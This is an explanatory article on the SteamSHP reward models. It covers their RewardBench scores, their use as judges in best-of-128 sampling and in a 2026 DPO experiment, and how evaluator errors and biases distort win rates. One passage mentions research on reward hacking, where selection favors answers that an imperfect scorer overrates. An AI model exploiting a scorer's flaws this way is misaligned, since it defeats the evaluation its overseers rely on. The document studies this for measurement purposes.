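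One possible explanation is that SteamSHP learned only from helpfulness labels. Two 7-billion-parameter models from PKU-Alignment, a research group at Peking University, offer a comparison. The group trained Beaver-reward to score helpfulness and Beaver-cost to score harm. The table also includes a 3-billion-parameter reward model that an independent developer trained on HH-RLHF. Its accuracy on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs is only 41.8%, which suggests it learned mainly from the dataset's helpfulness part.

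| Subset | SteamSHP-XL | HH-RLHF 3B | Beaver-reward | Beaver-cost | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Refuse offensive requests | 3.0 | 32.0 | 28.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 20.1 | 29.2 | 15.6 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| XSTest, should respond | 88.0 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 35.2 | 87.2 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 21.6 | 27.6 | 10.4 | 35.8 | 67.9 |
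| Math | 23.3 | 10.7 | 8.7 | 46.5 | 98.7 |
| Code, all six languages | 53.6 | 54.9 | 60.5 | 63.1 | 96.0 |

The three helpfulness models have similar results although they come from different developers and base models, and only SteamSHP's training data is known to include Reddit votes. Beaver-cost has the opposite problem and prefers refusals almost everywhere, even for most of the harmless requests. The labels are therefore a convincing explanation for SteamSHP's Safety score. Length may also contribute, since refusals are usually shorter than answers, and these subsets can't separate the two effects.

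Helpfulness labels alone don't explain XL's result on LLMBar Neighbor, where neither answer is a refusal. In each of its 134 pairs, the worse answer responds to a similar but different instruction, though it may look better written. XL chose the worse answer 78% of the time. If XL had ignored the question, it would have scored about 50% on answers of equal polish, so it must have favored something about the style or content of the wrong answers. RewardBench is designed to penalize such preferences. Its pairs were chosen so that the better answer is about as long as the worse one or shorter, which means a model that favors longer answers gains nothing and often loses points.

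### The math subset

The math subset, on which XL scored 23.3%, is a poor test of whether a model prefers bad mathematics. Every correct solution is a reference answer from a mathematics dataset, and every wrong one comes from a version of GPT-4, so a model can score close to 0% or 100% by preferring one style of writing, regardless of whether the mathematics is right.

The other models' scores suggest that this happened. An Open Assistant model with only 1.4 billion parameters scored 95.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 67.3%, Claude 3 Sonnet 49.8%, and another Open Assistant model 4.3%. These scores are unlikely to reflect the models' mathematical ability. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the format of the answers in the reasoning section may contain misleading cues of this kind.

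The code pairs mostly avoid the problem, because the correct and faulty programs often differ by only one or two tokens. XL scored 53.6% on them and Large 48.9%, so neither could reliably find the bug. The math and code results suggest that SteamSHP couldn't judge correctness in either subject and relied on style when the two answers differed in it.

A small base model is a weaker explanation for SteamSHP's results. XL scored less than two points higher overall than Large, a much smaller model. Two 12-billion-parameter models in the ranking scored 49.7 and 49.9, about the same as XL, while a 2-billion-parameter reward model built on Google's Gemma scored 64.2. The same developer's 3-billion-parameter HH-RLHF model scored 48.8. The age of the base model and the training data seem to matter more than size at this scale. Even so, only large models and models built on Llama 3 did well on both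 Chat Hard and Reasoning.

### Was the test fair to SteamSHP?

The Safety section tests SteamSHP on a use its makers warned against. A developer could still use it to judge helpfulness and leave harmful requests to a separate filter, and Lambert and colleagues accept that their benchmark may be unfair to systems built that way. Without the Safety section, XL's total would be 55.2, which is a fairer figure for a helpfulness model but still a poor one.

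SteamSHP reads both answers together, so their order could also have affected its scores. The paper doesn't report which answer came first or whether the group tried both orders. A strong bias toward position A would move all of XL's scores in the same direction, which doesn't fit results that range from 3% to 98.9%. A weak bias could still have shifted the code results by a few points.

SteamSHP's input format is also poorly suited to code. The prompt allows no line breaks within an answer, but line breaks and indentation are part of Python's syntax. Flattening the text may have removed information that XL needed, although a model trained on Reddit answers and chat would probably have struggled with code anyway.

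Three groups' measurements of the same model can be compared on the older datasets in Prior Sets. Stanford did not publish a separate figure for all of SHP, but its other results imply about 72.7%.

| Test set | Stanford | Meta | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 72.7 | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 73.1 | 66.8 | 63.3 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | – | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| OpenAI summaries | – | 54.7 | 53.2 |

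RewardBench reports a higher SHP figure than Stanford because it kept only pairs with a wider gap between the two comments' scores, while Stanford's test included many near-ties. SteamSHP-XL had the fourth-best result of any model on RewardBench's 1,741 pairs, 1.3 points behind the leader, while GPT-4 Turbo scored only 66.8%. Predicting Reddit votes evidently takes different skills from those that put GPT-4 Turbo near the top of the overall ranking.

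On Anthropic's helpfulness data the difference goes the other way. Stanford tested on 2,344 pairs and RewardBench has 6,192, so most of RewardBench's pairs were not in Stanford's test. The extra pairs probably come from Anthropic's later batches, whose more polished replies were harder to tell apart. If XL was right on 73.1% of the original pairs, an overall score of 63.3% means it was right on about 57% of the others. Meta's higher figure may reflect differences in how the two groups selected pairs or shortened long conversations.

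The summaries are a cleaner test of whether SteamSHP generalizes to another task, since they don't involve refusals or code. Both groups found that XL was right on them only slightly more often than chance.

### Later reward models

By the time Lambert and colleagues published their results, the best open reward models scored much higher than SteamSHP on nearly everything except Reddit votes. ArmoRM scored above 90% in Chat, Safety and Reasoning. Its developers trained it to predict numerical ratings of single responses, not just which of two responses people preferred.

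Later work moved to harder tests. *RM-Bench* covers chat, math, code and safety, and *JudgeBench* covers knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. The best models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, close to ten points above the best reward models in the papers that introduced those tests. With the same starting model, training on the new human preference data gave accuracy more than five points higher than training on the best of three earlier datasets. This gain from better labels on a modern base model supports the view that SteamSHP's size was not its main handicap.

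In RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, a model has to pick the best of four responses to most prompts, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* has results for 188 models and other test subjects, and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. SteamSHP's format would allow it to be tested either by scoring each response against a full stop or by comparing all six possible pairs.

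Small models with unusual input formats need careful setup on such a benchmark. In August 2026, *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model* tested a model with 184 million parameters on RewardBench 2. The benchmark's standard template left out a separator that the model had seen throughout its training, so the template had to be replaced. SteamSHP would also need its own template, because its one-letter answer depends on the exact form of the prompt.

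## SteamSHP as an automatic evaluator, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have also used SteamSHP to pick the best of several answers from a language model and to judge whether a training method improved a model.

### Choosing the best of 128 answers

Best-of-N sampling improves a language model's output without further training. The model writes N answers to a prompt, and the user sees only the one that a reward model scores highest. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) tried this with the two SteamSHP models and the Open Assistant reward model in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters wrote 128 answers to each prompt, and a stronger reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, judged the selected answers. They wanted imperfect scorers because they were studying reward hacking, in which selection favors answers that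 the scorer overrates.

In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with more reward models. They used 805 general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset and 1,000 prompts from each part of HH-RLHF. The table shows how closely each scorer's ranking of the 128 answers matched Eurus's (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) and how often Eurus preferred the scorer's pick to a random answer.

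| Prompts | Measure | SteamSHP-XL | SteamSHP-Large | Open Assistant | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Rank correlation | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| General | Pick beats random | 70.6% | 69.7% | 79.5% | 97.0% |
| Helpfulness | Rank correlation | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Helpfulness | Pick beats random | 84.9% | 76.3% | 76.4% | 99.2% |
| Harmlessness | Rank correlation | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
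| Harmlessness | Pick beats random | 53.7% | 47.3% | 73.3% | 92.9% |

SteamSHP was clearly useful on the helpfulness prompts, where XL did better than the Open Assistant model. These prompts come from a dataset that SteamSHP was partly trained on. On the harmlessness prompts, Large did no better than random choice, which fits Stanford's warning against using the models to judge harm. The answer most similar to the other 127, chosen without a reward model, beat Large's pick 57.4% of the time.

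A correlation is hard to compare with the accuracy figures from other tests. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of ρ means that two scorers order a random pair of answers the same way with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

SteamSHP-Large scores about 60% on the general instructions and SteamSHP-XL about 62%. XL reaches 67% on the helpfulness prompts, and Large only 53% on the harmlessness prompts. These figures are for pairs of answers from a single language model, and such answers are hard to tell apart.

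In a related experiment, Jinnai and colleagues found that Eurus agreed with GPT-4o about 71% of the time on AlpacaFarm and 75% on HH-RLHF, so some of SteamSHP's disagreements with Eurus may be due to errors in Eurus. But RM-Mistral-7B agreed with Eurus far more often than SteamSHP did on the same answers, so those errors can't explain most of SteamSHP's shortfall.

### A problem with the scale of the scores

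Ichihara and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer to which the Mistral model assigned a low probability. RLHF commonly uses a similar penalty to keep a model close to its starting point. Even at the smallest weight they tried, 0.0001, the penalty made SteamSHP's choices much worse. On the general instructions, picks made with the penalty beat those made without it only 26% of the time for both SteamSHP models, slightly less often than random answers did (about 30%). The penalty barely affected the Open Assistant model, whose picks with the penalty won 47.7% of the time.

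The cause is probably the narrow range of SteamSHP's scores. For one example prompt, Jinnai and colleagues report that the unweighted penalty had a standard deviation of 1,039 across 128 answers. A weight of 0.0001 reduces that to about 0.10. SteamSHP's scores against the null response nearly all lie between 0.8 and 1.0, so the penalty can easily outweigh the differences between them. Anyone using the raw probabilities as a reward in RLHF could run into the same problem. Using the log-odds instead would spread the scores out, but the developer would still have to tune the penalty's weight.

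### The 2026 test on Reddit questions

In March 2026, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić used SteamSHP-Large as the judge in an experiment on cheaper preference training. Their paper, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, examines whether a very small language model could replace most human labels. Their main results rely on other reward models and datasets. After a reviewer's comment, they added the SHP subreddits askacademia, askbaking, askengineers and askphilosophy.

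For each subreddit, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters learned from 30% of the preference pairs how to score answers. It then labeled the other 70% without using Reddit's labels. The new labels were used to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters through direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

The new method, CW-DPO, gives more weight to pairs on which the small model is more confident. If the small model gives its preferred answer a probability p, the pair's weight is 2p − 1, so a pair at 50% gets no weight and one at 75% gets half weight. Afzali and colleagues compared CW-DPO with WS-DPO, an earlier method that also uses a small model's labels but weights them equally, and with ordinary DPO on Reddit's own labels for the same 70% of pairs.

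SteamSHP-Large then scored answers from each model before and after DPO. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the model's answer scored higher after DPO, so 50% means no improvement. Across four subreddits and two model sizes, the average win rate was 53.9% with Reddit's labels, 55.8% with WS-DPO and 56.6% with CW-DPO. CW-DPO beat Reddit's labels in all eight comparisons and beat WS-DPO in six. WS-DPO did better with the 14-billion-parameter model on askengineers (57.2% to 55.4%) and askphilosophy (58.2% to 56.8%).

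Afzali and colleagues conclude that their method, CW-DPO, works across diverse domains, and cite an average relative improvement of 1.4% over WS-DPO. The absolute difference is 0.8 percentage points, which is too little evidence to show that CW-DPO is better than WS-DPO on SHP. The four subreddits have 6,567 test pairs in total. Even if every pair supplied a separate prompt for both model sizes, and the results were independent, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. Each method also had only one training run, and another run might have given a different result.

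The 2.7-point lead over Reddit's labels is too large to be sampling error alone, but it doesn't show that Reddit's labels produced a worse final model. Before DPO, each large model trained to imitate the preferred answers. Reddit's labels determined those answers in one condition and the small model's labels did in the others, so the models started DPO at different levels, and a model that starts out better has less room to improve. Using SteamSHP to compare the final models with each other would have been a more direct test.

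The paper also reports win rates with GPT-4 as the judge for the three main datasets, but the SHP results have only one judge. CW-DPO and its two variants had the best average in all six groups of results under both kinds of judge, although individual scores differed a lot between judges. One model trained on human labels beat its starting point 56.9% of the time according to a reward model and 43.9% according to GPT-4.

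### How an evaluator's errors change a win rate

Suppose that people would prefer system A's answer to system B's on 70% of prompts, and that the evaluator is right 65% of the time whichever system is better. It credits A with 65% of the prompts that A really wins and, by mistake, with 35% of those that B wins:

$$0.65 \times 0.70 + 0.35 \times 0.30 = 0.56$$

A clear advantage now looks like a slight one. In general, if the evaluator's accuracy is a and the true win rate is w, the measured rate is

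$$m = a\,w + (1-a)(1-w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{m-(1-a)}{2a-1}$$

The next table applies this to a true win rate of 70% and, in reverse, to CW-DPO's average of 56.6%. The last column shows roughly how many times more prompts a test needs to be as precise as one with a perfect evaluator.

| Evaluator's accuracy | Measured rate if the true rate is 70% | True rate if the measured rate is 56.6% | Prompts needed |
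|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 52% | impossible | 100× |
| 60% | 54% | 83% | 25× |
| 65% | 56% | 72% | 11× |
| 75% | 60% | 63% | 4× |
| 90% | 66% | 58% | 1.6× |

If an evaluator's errors are even, the rate it measures cannot exceed its accuracy, apart from sampling noise. The 2026 experiment, like Meta's, compared versions of one model, and SteamSHP-XL was right on only 52.8% of Meta's pairs. If SteamSHP-Large had been that inaccurate in 2026, an average of 56.6% would not have been possible with even errors. Either it was more accurate on Reddit questions, which is plausible, or it was responding to some systematic difference between the answers.

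A systematic bias is worse than even error because it can reverse the result. Suppose the evaluator favors long answers and A writes longer ones. It might be right 90% of the time when A's answer is better but only 40% of the time when B's is. If each system wins half the prompts, its accuracy is still 65%. Now suppose people prefer A on only 30% of prompts. The measured rate is

$$0.90 \times 0.30 + 0.60 \times 0.70 = 0.69$$

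The worse system appears to win by a wide margin, and testing more prompts would make the wrong answer look more certain. Errors spread evenly across both systems shrink the measured difference but leave the better system ahead, as long as the evaluator is right more than half the time. The length example is plausible, since XL's accuracy on RewardBench fell sharply when strong and weak chatbots wrote answers of equal length.

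Having people judge a sample of the same answers makes it possible to correct this error. Their judgments can be used to estimate a, the probability that the evaluator is right when A is better, and b, the probability that it is right when B is better. If the evaluator prefers A at rate m, the true rate is (m − 1 + b)/(a + b − 1). In the example, this corrects 69% to 30%. A single accuracy figure from another dataset isn't enough for this correction because it doesn't show which system the errors favor.

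### Training and judging on the same data

SteamSHP and the systems in the 2026 experiment were all trained on SHP. A system could therefore score well by picking up habits that Reddit voters reward, such as a joking tone, even if they don't make its answers more useful. SteamSHP would then be measuring how closely those answers resembled its own training data.

Memorization is unlikely to be the problem. Afzali and colleagues used the dataset's official splits, which keep each Reddit post in only one split, so neither SteamSHP nor the systems should have trained on the test posts. All three methods were also trained on the same forums, so a general preference for Reddit-style answers would help all of them to some extent.

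A stronger reply is that the system trained on Reddit's own labels came last, although it learned most directly from the signal that SteamSHP had learned. If circularity decided the ranking, that system should have come first. But the different starting points weaken this argument. A model that has already imitated the comments Reddit preferred may produce text that SteamSHP scores highly before DPO begins, which would leave less improvement to measure.

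Circularity is also a problem when one SteamSHP model is used to check the other. On answers to the AlpacaFarm instructions, Jinnai and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.66 between SteamSHP-Large and SteamSHP-XL. Large's correlation was only 0.29 with the Open Assistant model and 0.20 with PairRM, another preference model. Checking Large's results against XL's would therefore make Large look more reliable than it is.

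### Machine-written and long answers

The only machine-written text in SteamSHP's training data came from Anthropic's early models, but the 2026 experiment used SteamSHP to compare two answers from much newer models. Its accuracy on the SHP test set, where people wrote both answers, may not hold for that comparison.

In a separate experiment in the same paper, the small annotator labeled new answers as the larger model produced them, instead of pairs from a fixed dataset. On HH-RLHF the resulting system scored 55.1%, while one that used a dedicated reward model scored 85.3%. Afzali and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between the fixed pairs the annotator had learned from and the new text it had to judge. SteamSHP also learned from fixed pairs, so it may have the same weakness. The comparison is only partial, because a model trained on an annotator's labels learns to exploit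 the annotator's mistakes, while a final evaluation only records them.

Answers can also be too long for SteamSHP. It was trained on inputs of at most 500 tokens, including the question, but the paper's default settings allow answers of up to 512. A user can either cut off the end of a long answer, which leaves that part unjudged, or give SteamSHP a longer input than any it was trained on. The best-of-128 experiments fit the limit better because they capped prompts and answers at 256 tokens each.

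### Why researchers might still choose it

SteamSHP-Large is small enough to run on modest hardware, and scoring adds little to the time an experiment takes. Jinnai and colleagues timed best-of-128 sampling on an Nvidia T4, an inexpensive graphics processor. Generating the answers took 134 seconds, and scoring them with the Open Assistant model, which is roughly half the size of SteamSHP-Large, took 0.1 seconds.

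The model is also fixed, and anyone can download it and keep a copy. When a company changes or withdraws a commercial model that researchers use as a judge, nobody can reproduce the old scores. The change log on Stanford NLP's page for SteamSHP-Large shows documentation edits from its first week and, in April 2023, a copy in another file format, which shouldn't affect its predictions. With the same software and settings, a score from 2026 is comparable with one from 2023. SteamSHP's errors are repeatable too, but other researchers can look for them.

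If the goal is to write answers that Reddit forums would vote up, SteamSHP may be a better evaluator than a much larger model, since XL predicted votes far better than GPT-4 Turbo did on RewardBench's SHP pairs. This advantage may not hold for machine-written answers. The closest checks against human judges on such text are Meta's and the one on MT-Bench, which both tested XL but didn't use Reddit questions.
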